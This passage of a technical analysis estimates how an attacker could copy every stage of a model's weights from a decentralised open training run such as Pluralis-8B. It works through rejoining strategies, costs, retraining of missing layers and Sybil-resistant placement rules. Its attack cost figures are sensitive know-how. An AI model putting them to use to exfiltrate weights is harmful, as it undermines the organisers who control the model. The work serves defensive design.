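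At the top of their range, with p = 0.01 and 100 replicas, the approximation gives an attacker about a 1% chance of holding every stage when there are ten stages, and about a 10^−20 chance when there are 100. So random placement makes a single-moment attack practically impossible in a run with many stages, but not in one with few stages and many replicas. The 10^−20 figure would not apply if the run used load-directed placement and had room for newcomers. An attacker with 1% of the nodes in a run that size would have at least 100, enough for one on every stage.

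Replicating a stage makes it more reliable but less secret, because each replica is another place from which someone can copy its weights. Suppose each node is offline 10% of the time, independently of the others. A stage with three replicas is then unavailable 0.1% of the time, and one with six about one millionth of the time. By the same formula, an attacker who controls 1% of a large pool has a 3% chance of holding that stage at a given moment with three replicas and a 6% chance with six. With 16 replicas, her chance rises to 15%, while reliability improves by almost nothing useful. Organisers who use that many replicas mostly want the extra speed.

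## How much does leaving and rejoining help?

Rejoining lets an attacker use time in place of machines. If a run has 20 stages and gives each newcomer a random one, an attacker needs about 72 nodes on average to hold every stage at once. A single node can instead collect the stages one at a time, by joining about 72 times on average. Depending on the run's admission rules, that could take less than two days, or the node could get the same stage every time it rejoins.

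### If every time step were a new draw

Long and colleagues extend their single-moment approximation, in which each slot goes to the attacker with probability p, by assuming that the system refills every slot at random at each time step. The formula for T steps follows in a few lines:

- Each stage has R slots, and the system fills them T times. The attacker misses all of these RT chances with probability (1 − p)^(RT).
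- He therefore gets that stage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
- He needs all S stages. If we treat them as independent, P(coverage) = [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.
- When pRT is much smaller than 1, the expression in square brackets is close to pRT, so P(coverage) ≈ (pRT)^S.

Long and colleagues conclude from the last line that even a small p can ensure success once T reaches about 1/(pR), because pRT is then 1. But the approximation only works when pRT is small. For example, an attacker with one of 1,000 nodes competing for 200 slots could have p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20. He would win 0.2 of a slot per time step on average.

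| Time steps (T) | Average draws so far | Approximation, (pRT)^S | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10^−20 | 4 × 10^−21 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000000008 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 0.05 |
| 338 | 68 | 4 × 10^10 | 0.50 |
| 525 | 105 | 3 × 10^14 | 0.90 |

At 100 steps, the approximation gives the attacker a 100% chance of having collected every stage, but the true chance is about one in 10,000. He has made 20 draws on average by then, which is enough only if every draw gives him a different stage, and he will typically still lack seven stages.

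The approximation leaves out the logarithm of the number of stages. After T steps, the attacker lacks about S × e^(−pRT) stages on average. That average falls to one when pRT reaches ln S, which is 3.0 for 20 stages. He has an even chance of having every stage slightly later, at T ≈ (ln S + 0.37)/(pR), or 336 steps in this example. Reaching an even chance therefore takes 3.4 times as long as 1/(pR) with 20 stages, and five times as long with 100.

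Long and colleagues note that their approximation is an overestimate, so an organiser who relies on it will err on the side of caution. The error matters little to their argument because they expect T to be millions or billions of steps.

### Real nodes keep their stage

The assumption that the system redraws every slot at each step matters much more. A step is the interval between two boundary transforms, which Long and colleagues set at 30 seconds in an example with a finished model. Forty days contain 115,200 steps, so the attacker with one node in 1,000 would make about 23,000 draws. In a real run, a node normally keeps its stage for as long as it stays, so someone who joins once and stays for 40 days makes one draw.

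Long and colleagues recommend that nodes keep their stage, and say that mechanisms to prevent easy switching would reduce the attacker's chances "slightly". The reduction seems much larger than that, because if nodes keep their stage, the number of time steps no longer matters and the attacker gets a new draw only by rejoining.

It is therefore better to count draws. Suppose the attacker runs *a* nodes, and each needs τ days to join, copy its shard, leave and get back in. In T days he makes about aT/τ draws. Under random placement he needs S × H_S of them on average, as in the coupon collector problem, so

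average time to coverage ≈ τ × S × H_S / a.

The two models give the same result once we convert steps into draws. In the time-step model, the attacker in the table needs H_S/(pR), or 360 steps, on average. At 0.2 draws per step, that is 72 draws.

In a 40-day run with 20 stages, where each visit takes a day including the wait to rejoin, an attacker with one node makes 40 draws and has a 4% chance of collecting every stage. With two nodes he makes 80 draws and has a 71% chance, and with three his chance is 96%. An organiser who has checked that the run is safe against one persistent node therefore still knows little about whether it is safe against three.

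The attacker's bill depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on how he divides them among machines. If he pays g dollars an hour for a machine, ties it up for h hours per visit, and pays k dollars for each admission, the average total is

S × H_S × (g × h + k).

The admission cost k is what each newcomer must pay to join the run, such as a deposit or the price of a new identity. Cruz paid $1.25 an hour for each datacentre GPU in Orion-100B. At that rate, a one-day visit costs $30 and the 72 visits cost about $2,160. One machine for 72 days costs the same as 72 machines for one day, so rejoining saves the attacker no machine time, but he needs far fewer machines at once and is less conspicuous. An admission cost of $100 per visit would raise his total to about $9,400.

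The time per visit usually matters more than the number of stages. If the run has free places and a new node receives its shard within minutes, a visit might take half an hour. One machine could then make 72 draws, the average needed for 20 stages, in 36 hours for $45. Splitting the model into 40 stages would raise the average to 171 draws. Stretching each visit to a day would multiply the attacker's time and machine cost by 48.

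### A lone node may return to the gap it left

So far, the attacker has received a random stage on every visit. Load-directed placement can help an attacker who brings many nodes at once, but it can also prevent someone with only one node from collecting every layer.

Suppose the toy run has four stages with three replicas each, and the attacker holds one slot, on stage 3, while other people hold the other eleven. When he leaves, stage 3 is the only stage short of a machine, so if nobody else has joined or left, the system sends him back there, however many times he rejoins. The system doesn't need to identify him, because it would assign any newcomer to the same gap. Long and colleagues make a similar point: when few other nodes are waiting, an attacker's nodes will probably get their old slots back even under new identities. Withdrawing several nodes together doesn't help him either, because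 they refill the gaps they left.

However, this only works if the run is uneven without him. Suppose there are eight other nodes, two on each stage. Whenever the attacker leaves, all four stages have the same number of nodes, so he is assigned to one at random when he returns. With nine other nodes, spread as evenly as possible, he can reach three stages; with ten he can reach two, and with eleven only one. So if nobody else moves, he can collect every stage only when the other nodes are evenly divided among the stages.

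The protection weakens when other participants leave and join too. If someone leaves stage 1 while the attacker is away from stage 3, both stages are short a participant, and he has an even chance of getting stage 1, which is new to him. If another newcomer fills the gap on stage 3 before he returns, he has to join a different stage.

We can put a rough number on this. Let r be the chance that a return is a fresh random draw, and suppose that otherwise he gets the stage he has just left. His first visit always gives him something new, and all the others take 1/r times as many attempts as before. The average number of visits is therefore

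1 + (S × H_S − 1)/r.

Collecting all 20 stages takes 72 visits on average if every return is assigned a stage at random, 143 if half of them are, and about 710 if one in ten is.

In a busy run, r is probably close to 1. After Pluralis-8B opened to contributors, one joined about every 70 minutes. During the median wait of 5.8 hours, roughly five other nodes would have joined, and one of them would almost certainly have filled the gap. A quiet run with free places is therefore a good target for someone with a machine for every stage, but often a poor one for someone who keeps rejoining with a single machine, while in a busy run both have to rely on chance.

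### Waiting periods and queues

A compulsory wait before each admission makes every visit longer, so the time needed to collect every layer grows in proportion. Long and colleagues propose that newcomers wait for two time steps, or one minute in their example, to stop a machine from moving to another stage before the weights have changed. That wait would hardly affect the number of draws over several weeks. With a wait of one week, however, one node would need well over a year to make 72 draws.

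Long waits also hurt honest contributors, who often leave and return. About half of the clients that Avraham and colleagues admitted to Pluralis-8B came back at least once. Crashes, lost connections and interrupted rentals could explain most of these returns. According to *Running Agora*, Pluralis Research's guide for contributors, they can rejoin at any time. An organiser could spare most honest contributors the wait by letting a known identity return to its old stage at once and delaying only new identities.

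The wait also has to tie up hardware. Suppose each new identity must wait a week, but the system doesn't check for a working machine until the end. An attacker with one machine could register a new identity every day. After the first week, he would be back to one draw a day, so the rule would delay him by a week in total instead of a week per draw.

Long and colleagues also suggest favouring the nodes that have waited longest. Over a long run, this gives an attacker about as many draws as a lottery for each place would. Suppose 40 nodes are always waiting and 20 places open every day. The average wait is two days whether the system admits nodes in order of arrival or by lottery, because the same number of nodes share the same number of places.

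The order of the queue matters more to an attacker in a hurry. In the lottery, he has a one in 40 chance of winning the next place and could get two different stages within hours. Admitting nodes in the order they joined the queue prevents this, but by the time he reaches the front, others will normally have filled the gap he left, so the run can no longer protect itself by sending him back to the stage he already had.

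Pluralis Research explains that Pluralis-8B had no waiting list, so a place went to whoever happened to ask soon after it opened. About one in five admitted clients got in on their first request.

A tenth of the admitted clients waited at least 48 hours for a place, and another 40% waited at least 5.8 hours, so the average wait was at least seven hours. Contributors could hold only five of the seven stages, and collecting all five would take 11.4 random draws on average. If returning clients waited as long as the others, a collector with one node would have spent at least three days waiting for places. That is a significant delay, but it is short compared with the almost five weeks that the run was open to contributors.

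### Copies that honest participants leave behind

A collector may not have to rejoin, because other people's arrivals and departures also spread copies of the model. Anyone who has held a stage could have kept its weights and might later share them with a group trying to assemble the full set.

Suppose N people have held each stage at some point, and each of them shares a copy with probability q, independently of the others. All N holders of a stage keep it to themselves with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that the group gets every stage is

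P(coverage) = (1 − (1 − q)^N)^S.

This is the time-step formula with q in place of p and N in place of RT. The important difference is that N includes people who have left.

Suppose a model has seven stages and 5% of holders would share. If ten people hold each stage and nobody leaves, the chance of a complete set is 0.002. If people come and go until 47 have held each stage, still with only ten at a time, the chance rises to 0.52. It rises because the average number of willing sharers per stage goes from 0.5 to 2.35, even though the participants are just as trustworthy and the run is no bigger.

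Churn among honest participants therefore weakens the protection, even if no attacker ever joins. People who leave keep their shards, so the number who could share a stage never falls. For an even chance of collecting every stage, a pool needs 21% of holders to cooperate when N is 10, but only 5% when N is 47.

In Pluralis-8B, about 12 contributor nodes held each open stage at any one time. If each node belonged to a different person, N would be 12, and if 5% of those people were willing to share, those willing would have had a 2% chance of assembling all five open stages. Over the whole run, 176 operators took part. Each must have held at least one stage, so at least 35 operators held an average stage at some point, which raises the chance to about 40%. If the 330 nodes all belonged to people who decided separately, and each node held only one stage, N would be 66 and the chance 84%.

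These percentages depend heavily on q, and the 5% figure is only an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how many contributors would keep their shards or give them away. The number might be tiny if contributors expect a share of the model's earnings, and larger among people who have left with nothing to lose. The shards would also come from different points in a five-week run, so a complete set might not be a working model.

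Some contributors would bring more than one stage to the pool. Operators in Pluralis-8B joined almost four times on average. If each visit was a fresh random draw, four visits would have given an operator about three of the five body stages, even if they weren't trying to collect them. This would not happen if returning nodes always got their old stage back.

People don't make these decisions independently, and the effect depends on who decides together. Suppose 47 nodes have held each stage, but they belong to only ten operators, each of whom shares all of their copies of that stage or none. Then N is 10, and the chance of a complete set falls from 0.52 back to 0.002. N should be the number of separate decisions, which may be much smaller than the number of nodes or visits.

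A shared cause that affects holders of every stage works differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the organisers break a promise to pay contributors, in which case half of all holders share their copies, and that otherwise nobody does. The average value of q is still 5%. With ten holders per stage, the chance of a complete set is about 10%, or 60 times what the formula gives. With 47 holders per stage it is also about 10%, much less than the formula's 52%. The formula can greatly underestimate the risk in a small, stable group because a single event can produce a full set that would otherwise take many unlikely decisions. An offer to buy shards could have the same effect.

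### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone collecting every stage of a model from an open training run. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because copying doesn't affect a node's work and a successful collector might keep quiet. There have also been few runs to attack, and the models have not been especially valuable. Long and colleagues tested their defence in simulations on a single machine, so their results don't show how collection would go in a live run.

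The closest precedent is Vanish, a 2009 system for messages that were supposed to become unreadable after a few hours. It encrypted each message, split the key into pieces, and scattered them across a public file-sharing network of about a million computers. The network deleted stored data after eight hours, which was meant to destroy the key. To defeat Vanish, someone had to copy enough pieces before the network deleted them.

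*Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) describes collecting a network's stored data by rejoining repeatedly. The network copied data to newcomers as soon as they arrived, so each attacking node could stay for about three minutes, record what it received, and rejoin elsewhere under another identity. One node could take on 160 identities in eight hours. The paper's formula for the effective number of identities is the same as aT/τ, the number of nodes times the length of the attack divided by the length of a visit. The attack could recover the keys to more than 99% of messages.

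Vanish's designers estimated that a Sybil attack would cost about $860,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues got that down to $5,900. They say the designers overestimated the cost of running each identity and overlooked more efficient strategies such as rejoining. The designers also assumed that an attacker's success would rise in proportion to the share of the data he copied, but it jumps once he has most of it. The 40-day example has a similar jump, from 4% with one node to 71% with two.

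Each draw should take more resources for layer shards than for pieces of a Vanish key. A key piece was at most 51 bytes, and one internet address could support thousands of identities with no GPU. An average shard of Pluralis-8B is about 2.5 gigabytes, and the run admitted only machines that met its hardware requirements. An attacker could also miss a few pieces of a key because it had spares, but a model collector needs a copy of every stage or has to train a replacement. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that stricter rules for identities would make Vanish secure on a public network. They thought a privately run network would remove the Sybil threat, but its users would have to trust the operator, which Vanish was designed to avoid. Agora's authorizer is a compromise between a public and a private network, since a central operator controls admission but strangers can still join.

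## Does the attacker need every stage, and do old shards still fit?

An attacker who has collected most of a model can train the missing layers instead of collecting them. If that takes little compute, a run can be unsafe even when nobody is likely to collect every layer. The age of the shards helps the organisers, because a complete set may be of little use if its shards come from different weeks of training.

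### Stopping a few stages short

The last few stages take most of the draws. Under random placement, an attacker who is content to stop with m stages missing avoids the m longest waits in the coupon collector sum, which leaves

expected draws = S/S + S/(S − 1) + … + S/(m + 1) = S × (H_S − H_m).

With seven stages, collecting all but one takes 11.15 draws on average instead of 18.15, so the last stage alone costs seven.

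| Stages | Full set | One missing | Two missing | Five missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 26.3 |
| 100 | 519 | 419 | 369 | 290 |

The difference is larger for an attacker with limited time. In the earlier example of a 40-day run with 20 stages and one draw a day, a single node has a 4% chance of collecting every stage, a 20% chance of missing at most one, and a 50% chance of missing at most two.

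Load-directed placement changes this. An attacker who gets a different stage with every node saves only one node for each stage he does without.

Even an attacker who could stop early will usually keep rejoining if he can, because collecting the last stage is likely to cost less than retraining it. At $30 for a one-day visit, the last of 20 stages costs $600 on average. If the model cost $1 million to train, retraining that stage would save money only if it cost less than 0.06% of the original training cost. Incomplete sets matter mainly when the run ends too soon or when the attacker can't get access to some stages.

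### What it costs to train the missing layers

Long and colleagues consider an attacker who has a large part of the weights, keeps them fixed and trains only the rest. The excludability ratio, α, is the compute this takes divided by the compute needed to train the whole model. They think a ratio above 0.1 very likely puts the attack out of reach for individuals and coalitions, but this depends on how much the whole model costs to train. At a ratio of 0.1, the attack would cost $30 million for a $300 million model, but $50,000 for a $500,000 model, which a small company could pay.

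Freezing the collected layers saves only part of the computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole model and the gradient has to travel back from the output to the missing stage. In normal training, about a third of the computation goes on the forward pass, a third on sending gradients back and a third on working out corrections to the weights. With seven equal stages, training only the last one takes about 43% of the normal computation per example, and training only the first takes 71%. A low α therefore requires the missing layers to learn from far fewer examples than the original model did.

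Research on pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller, gives some idea of how many layers an attacker needs. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and removed 16 of its 32 layers. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 68.6% to 41.5%. They then trained the remaining model, and accuracy rose to 60.7% after 10 billion tokens and 64.4% after 50 billion. Because the smaller model uses less compute per token, this took roughly 3% and 14% of the compute used to train the original. The last few points took much more training, and after 500 billion tokens accuracy was 68.1%, still slightly below the original.

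The team also trained models of the same reduced shape from scratch, which allows a rough estimate of α. Training the surviving layers on 10 billion tokens gave the same average accuracy as training from scratch on 50 billion, so it took about a fifth as many tokens. The saving was smaller at higher quality, where 250 billion tokens roughly matched 500 billion from scratch. With only four layers left, the advantage after 50 billion tokens was 0.7 percentage points, and with two layers there was none.

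When Xu and colleagues also counted the original model's training, training from scratch did better than removing layers. This doesn't help a defender, because somebody other than the attacker paid for the original training.

A single missing stage seems to be much easier to replace. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied training runs that lose every copy of a stage. They replaced the lost stage with a weighted average of its two neighbours and continued training. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, this worked better than copying one neighbour, and both worked far better than restarting the stage from random weights.

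Their timings imply that, with a 5% chance of losing a stage each hour, this model needed about 14,500 iterations to reach the quality an undamaged run reached in 10,000. At that rate the run lost a stage about 18 times, so each loss added about 250 iterations, or 2.5% of a full run. If the 5% applied to each stage separately, there were more losses and each added fewer iterations. Some losses also came early, when the stage had not learned much.

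| Layers missing | Model | Further training | Comparable training from scratch | Implied α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 24 | 0.5 billion parameters | about 250 iterations | 10,000 iterations | 0.025 or less | Blagoev and colleagues |
| 16 of 32 | 8 billion | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 0.2 | Xu and colleagues |
| 16 of 32 | 8 billion | 250 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 0.5 | Xu and colleagues |
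| 28 of 32 | 8 billion | 50 billion tokens | slightly over 50 billion tokens | nearly 1 | Xu and colleagues |

These are proxies for α, since neither team froze the surviving layers. Xu and colleagues also removed the consecutive layers that the model could best do without, and didn't replace them. An attacker would fill the gap with new layers, but couldn't choose which stages were missing.

The damage depends heavily on which layers are missing. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, removing layers in pairs. In each model, removing any one of three to five pairs more than doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and these were usually the first pairs. The team also bridged gaps with a simple linear map, without retraining. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best choice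 of eight layers to remove raised perplexity from 13.7 to 22.2, and the best choice of twelve raised it to 35.1. The method can't bridge a gap at the start of the model, and it needs the intact model's activations to fit the map.

Blagoev and colleagues' basic method can't replace the first or last stage either, because each has only one neighbour, and the method fails if two adjacent stages are lost. An extended version can replace both the first and last stages, but only because the organisers train the neighbouring stages to stand in for them, which an attacker can't arrange.

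The idea of repairing a model after removing layers is slightly older. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) chose which blocks of layers to remove by how similar the layers were, then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. An attacker might also fill a gap by training new layers to reproduce the missing stage's outputs from its inputs, or by training on the finished model's answers (distillation).

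α is probably a few percent or less when one middle stage is missing, and between 0.2 and 0.5 when half the layers are missing. The first figure comes from a small model. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models have more redundancy, which would make that figure lower.

### Shards from different dates

Training changes weights quickly at first because the model's errors are large and easy to reduce. The changes are slower near the end because the size of each correction depends on the learning rate, which organisers usually lower as training goes on. Xu and colleagues, for instance, raised it over the first 5% of training and then reduced it along a cosine curve.

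If we ignore the short rise at the start and assume that the rate falls to zero, the share of the total learning rate still to come after a fraction x of training is

(1 − x) − sin(πx)/π.

If the learning rate follows a cosine decay to zero, 18% of its total over the run remains at the halfway point, 1.3% with a fifth of the run to go, and 0.16% with a tenth to go. If the rate falls only to a tenth of its peak, the last tenth of the run accounts for about 2% of the total. The weights' movement won't match these figures exactly, since some corrections cancel out, and small late changes can still improve a model noticeably. But two shards from the last few days of a 40-day run should be far more alike than two from the first few days, unless the run kept its learning rate high until the end.

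A model can tolerate small mismatches. Agora's replicas average only 5% of their weights at a time, so they can differ slightly. Averaging all of the weights took 400 steps in Pluralis-8B and takes 100 in the newer layout that Pluralis Research describes. Training still worked even though an example could pass through any combination of replicas.

This tolerance has limits. In tests on models of about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in the averaging, and recovered once they removed the failing nodes. Also, 400 steps was less than 1% of the Pluralis-8B run, so the run is evidence about shards that are a few hours apart, but not weeks apart.

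Designers of training systems generally assume that old weights can't be used as they are. Agora makes newcomers catch up before they contribute. In *ZeroLock* (2026), which describes another way of training in stages, a stage restored from an old checkpoint replays the updates it missed. Blagoev and colleagues assume that a returning node's weights are too outdated to use. These rules are sensible for a live run, where one stale stage can spoil everyone's work. But a collector only needs a better starting point than random weights, because he can train the assembled model further himself.

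Organisers can measure how quickly shards go stale in their own run, since they have the checkpoints. They could join stages saved on different days, then measure how much the error rises and how much training it takes to bring it back down. That would give them α for a complete but mismatched set. They can also deliberately make shards from different times incompatible, instead of relying on the weights' natural movement.

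### When collecting is worthwhile

If only shards from the last W days of training are useful, an attacker has to make all his draws in that time. With τ days per visit, he needs about

a = τ × S × H_S / W

nodes. For 20 stages and one-day visits, this comes to two nodes if the whole 40-day run counts, nine if only the last eight days do, and 18 if only the last four do. But if a visit takes half an hour, one node can make 192 draws in four days, far more than the 72 it needs on average. Staleness therefore protects a run only if visits are slow.

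It also reduces the danger from honest participants who keep their copies. In the earlier example, where 47 people had held each of seven stages, the chance of a full set was 52%. If only copies from the last tenth of the run are useful, about 14 people have a useful copy of each stage, and the chance falls to about 1%.

An organiser might want to stop admitting newcomers near the end of training, but that would be difficult in a run like Pluralis-8B, where the average visit lasted about three days. If nodes left at a steady rate, only about a quarter of the contributors would remain after four days without new arrivals, so the organiser would need enough machines of its own to finish the run.

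A finished model doesn't change while it is only being served, so a shard from the first day of service fits one from two years later, and the attacker can take as long as he likes. Long and colleagues therefore call this the hardest case to defend. The number of honest people who have held each stage also keeps growing, and their copies don't go out of date. An attacker can therefore usefully collect shards at the end of training and for as long as the model is in use.

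Serving a model can also take fewer stages than training it, because a node that only runs the model doesn't store gradients or optimizer state and so has room for more layers. At two bytes per parameter, all of Pluralis-8B takes about 17 GB, which fits on one of the 24 GB graphics cards that contributors used. Anyone who served it in seven stages would be doing so to keep the weights secret, and would get slower answers.

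### Keeping some stages on trusted machines

Reserving at least one stage for machines the organisers trust, as in Pluralis-8B, is the only placement rule that makes it impossible, rather than unlikely, for an attacker to collect every stage. It also doesn't depend on identity checks.

But reserving a stage only forces the attacker to train the missing part, so it is worth no more than α. Reserving one stage out of six might add 2.5% or less of the cost of training from scratch. In a model with 100 stages, one reserved stage would be 1% of the layers. Organisers who want a high α have to reserve a large part of the model and supply a similarly large part of the computing power. With equal stages, reserving half the layers means providing about half the compute, which defeats much of the purpose of inviting contributors.

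An attacker who collects only some stages can do better by choosing the right ones. The results on removing layers suggest collecting the first stage, which is both important and hard to patch if missing. In *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models with some public and some secret layers, and they also favour hiding the layers nearest the input. Secret layers near the output are easier to replicate by distillation.

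Pluralis-8B did well by this standard because its head and tail, which held nearly half its parameters, were both closed. For a contributor with all five body stages, α would probably have been closer to the figures for half the layers than to the figure for one stage. Pluralis may open the head in future runs and keep only the tail closed, but closing the head and opening the tail would be better for secrecy.

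The organisers have to reserve a stage from early on. If contributors hold it until the organisers take it back for the last fifth of the run, the contributors' copies miss only about 1.3% of the total learning rate and would be a much better starting point than an average of the neighbouring stages.

Reserving stages also brings back the central party that decentralised training is meant to avoid. Every training example and every query to the finished model has to pass through the trusted machines. Their owner can stop the run, refuse users or change the price, and if the machines fail, neither training nor use of the model can continue. For anyone worried about misuse, that control is an advantage. The organisers could divide the reserved stages among several independent holders so that none has the whole reserved part, but contributors would then have to trust those holders not to pool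 what they have.

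## Does moving participants around help the defender or the attacker?

Moving nodes between stages makes a training run harder to sabotage but easier to copy. A saboteur needs many nodes on one stage at the same time, and moving nodes breaks up such groups. Someone copying the model only has to hold each stage once, so every move to a new stage brings them closer to the full set. Moving nodes is therefore safe for secrecy only if old copies of a stage soon stop being useful.

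### The join-leave attack

Most research on moving participants is about peer-to-peer networks, where thousands of computers share storage or other work without a central server. Many of these networks divide their members into small groups, each responsible for part of the data. Group members check each other by voting, so a group works correctly as long as most of its members are honest. If a clear majority of the whole network is honest and the groups are large enough, assigning members at random gives nearly every group an honest majority.

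In a join-leave attack, an attacker has a malicious node rejoin until it lands in the target group, then keeps it there and repeats the process with the next node. With 100 groups, each attempt has a 1% chance of hitting the target, so placing ten nodes in one group takes 1,000 joins on average. Scheideler (2005), in *How to Spread Adversarial Nodes?*, proved that placing newcomers at random cannot stop this attack on its own. An attacker with enough nodes to fill half a group can take it over, and the number of joins needed grows only in proportion to network size.

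In a training run, the groups are the stages. An attacker who held most of a stage's replicas could dominate the average of their weights and corrupt that part of the model.

### Moving a few nodes at every join

A network could undo the attack by reassigning every member whenever somebody joins, but that would be far too disruptive. Scheideler's k-rotation rule moves only a few nodes. (Here k is a number of nodes, not the admission cost.) When a node joins:

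1. The newcomer takes the place of a randomly chosen node.
2. The displaced node takes the place of another random node, and this continues until k − 1 nodes have lost their places.
3. The last displaced node moves to a new place at a random position.

With k = 3, newcomer A takes B's place, B takes C's place, and C gets a new one.

Scheideler proved that with k of at least 3, the attacker will almost certainly never get half of any group, as long as the ratio of malicious to honest nodes stays below 1 − 2/k. For k = 3, the limit is one malicious node for every three honest ones, or a quarter of the network. With k = 2, an attacker with only as many nodes as one group contains can still get half of a group.

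The k-cuckoo rule, described in *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Awerbuch and Scheideler, 2006), tolerates more malicious nodes. Every node has a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each group consists of the nodes in one section of the line. When a node joins, it gets a random point, and all the nodes in a short interval around that point, about k on average, move to new random points without displacing anyone else. The groups stay balanced in size and keep their honest majorities as long as the ratio of malicious to honest nodes is below 1 − 1/k. For k = 3, this means malicious nodes must make up less than 40% of the network.

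Both results hold with high probability over a very large number of joins, but only if the groups grow with the logarithm of the network's size. They also require random numbers that the attacker can't influence. Awerbuch and Scheideler explain that an attacker who can abort a draw after seeing the result can try again until she gets one she likes. This is less of a problem in a system like Agora, where the operator's server assigns the stages.

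The attacker must also be unable to force honest nodes out of the network, for example by overloading their connections. Gambs, Guerraoui and colleagues (2011) note in *Scalable and Secure Aggregation in Distributed Networks* that a different protocol covers that case, but it requires less than a fifth of the network to be malicious, rather than nearly half.

In groups of practical size, the cuckoo rule performs much worse than the theory suggests. In *Commensal Cuckoo*, Sen and Freedman (2012) simulated the rule for 100,000 rejoins and counted a failure when malicious nodes exceeded a third of any group. With an average group size of 64, a network of 8,192 nodes could tolerate only about 0.2% malicious nodes. Those 16 or so nodes would not make up a third of an average group even if they all landed in the same one. The rule failed because group sizes became uneven and because several malicious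 nodes sometimes joined the same group in quick succession. With k = 4, a single join displaced between 0 and 18 nodes.

Sen and Freedman's improved rule displaces a steadier number of nodes, and a group refuses newcomers until it has received enough displaced nodes from other groups. The rule tolerated at least 32 times as many malicious nodes as the original, partly because it generally moves more nodes per join. But their groups had 64 nodes, four times as many as a stage with 16 replicas, so these results don't show that any such rule would protect a run like Pluralis-8B.

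Some blockchains that split their work among committees use similar rules. *RapidChain*, for example, moves a constant number of nodes between committees in each round. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) argues that this is too few if an attacker can plan several rounds ahead, and proposes moving a constant fraction of each committee instead. Moving more nodes takes more time and bandwidth, but it reveals little on a public blockchain, where anyone can already read the records. In a training run with secret weights, it would also spread the shards more widely among participants.

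### Moving a newcomer again later

When a node joins, proactive resampling schedules later moves for that node only. If it joins at time step t, it gets a new random group at steps t + 2, t + 4, t + 8, t + 16 and so on. An attacker can rejoin until she gets the group she wants, but the system will soon move her node out of it. The moves become rarer the longer a node stays, so its total number of moves grows only with the logarithm of time.

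*Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics* (Haeupler and Paramonov, April 2026) compares these rules. With n participants and g groups, proactive resampling limits the chance that a given participant is in a given group at a given time to (log n)/g, up to a constant factor, compared with 1/g under purely random assignment. The chance that a given set of participants are all in the same group at a given time also falls exponentially with the size of the set. These results apply when the chance of being assigned to each group stays fixed.

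The cuckoo and rotation rules give no such protection. Haeupler and Paramonov point out that under either rule, a malicious participant can choose its own group by rejoining. They prove that under the cuckoo rule, an attacker can gather a chosen set of nodes in one group, as long as the set is no larger than 1/(2k) of the average group size. If groups average 120 members and k = 3, the attacker can bring 20 particular nodes together. Twenty nodes are not a majority, so this doesn't violate the rule's guarantee, but it would be extremely unlikely under random assignment.

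Proactive resampling has its own weakness, which Haeupler and Paramonov call temporal selection. It arises when an attacker can change the odds between attempts. Suppose she makes three attempts, each with a one in four chance of success, which gives her a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If she can raise the odds to one in three after the first failure and one in two after the second, that chance rises to 75%, even though she never repeats an attempt. In a larger construction that assigns jobs to machines, an attacker could put about 100 out of 10,000 jobs on one machine, while a fresh assignment at any single moment would put only a handful there on average. This construction disproved a published guarantee for proactive resampling.

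The odds also change in this way under load-directed placement, because an attacker can open gaps on a stage by withdrawing her own nodes. But this only steers newcomers towards a stage she already has, so it is more useful for sabotage than for collecting layers.

Haeupler and Paramonov's remedy is the temporal aggregation principle, which requires that the current assignments at any time come from only a few moments. An attacker can then exploit the odds at only those moments, rather than choosing a favourable moment for each node. Their method, landmark resampling, does this by scheduling nodes' moves to coincide. For example, a node that joins at time 5 moves at times 8, 16, 32 and 64, while one that joins at time 11 moves at 14, 20, 32 and 64. From time 32 onwards, the two nodes move together. After T time steps, the number of malicious nodes in a group exceeds what a fresh assignment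 would produce by at most a factor proportional to log T, with high probability.

### A majority in one stage or one node in every stage

All these rules limit how many malicious nodes can gather in one place, but an attacker who wants to collect every layer benefits from spreading out. Suppose she has seven nodes in a run with seven stages and 16 replicas of each. If the rules work perfectly, they put one of her nodes on each stage. She then has only one of the 16 votes at each stage, so she can do little damage to the training, but her nodes hold the whole model between them.

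A saboteur also has to hold a majority of a group all at once, and loses it when the system moves her nodes away, but a collector keeps the layers he has copied when his node is moved. Each forced move gives him another chance to get a layer he lacks, and he doesn't have to leave, wait for a place, meet the admission requirements again or use a new identity.

Under the cuckoo rule, each join displaces about k nodes. An attacker who owns a share p of the nodes in the run therefore gets, on average, about k × p extra draws per join. With k = 4 and three of 60 nodes, she gets one extra draw for every five joins. Pluralis-8B had about 20 joins a day while it was open to contributors, which would have given her about four extra draws a day. Collecting its five open stages takes 11.4 random draws on average. Her three nodes would already have given her three, so she could have expected to finish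 in about two days without rejoining.

The rotation rule gives the attacker slightly fewer extra draws, (k − 1) × p per join. A more thorough method gives many more. In *Highly Dynamic Distributed Computing with Byzantine Failures* (Guerraoui, Huc and Kermarrec, 2012), the group that receives a newcomer swaps all of its members with random nodes from other groups. With 12 nodes in each group, that moves about 24 nodes per join.

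The table applies these rules to a run based on Pluralis-8B, with 60 contributor nodes on five open stages and 669 joins. It follows one node that stays in the run from the first join to the last. For proactive resampling, each join counts as one time step.

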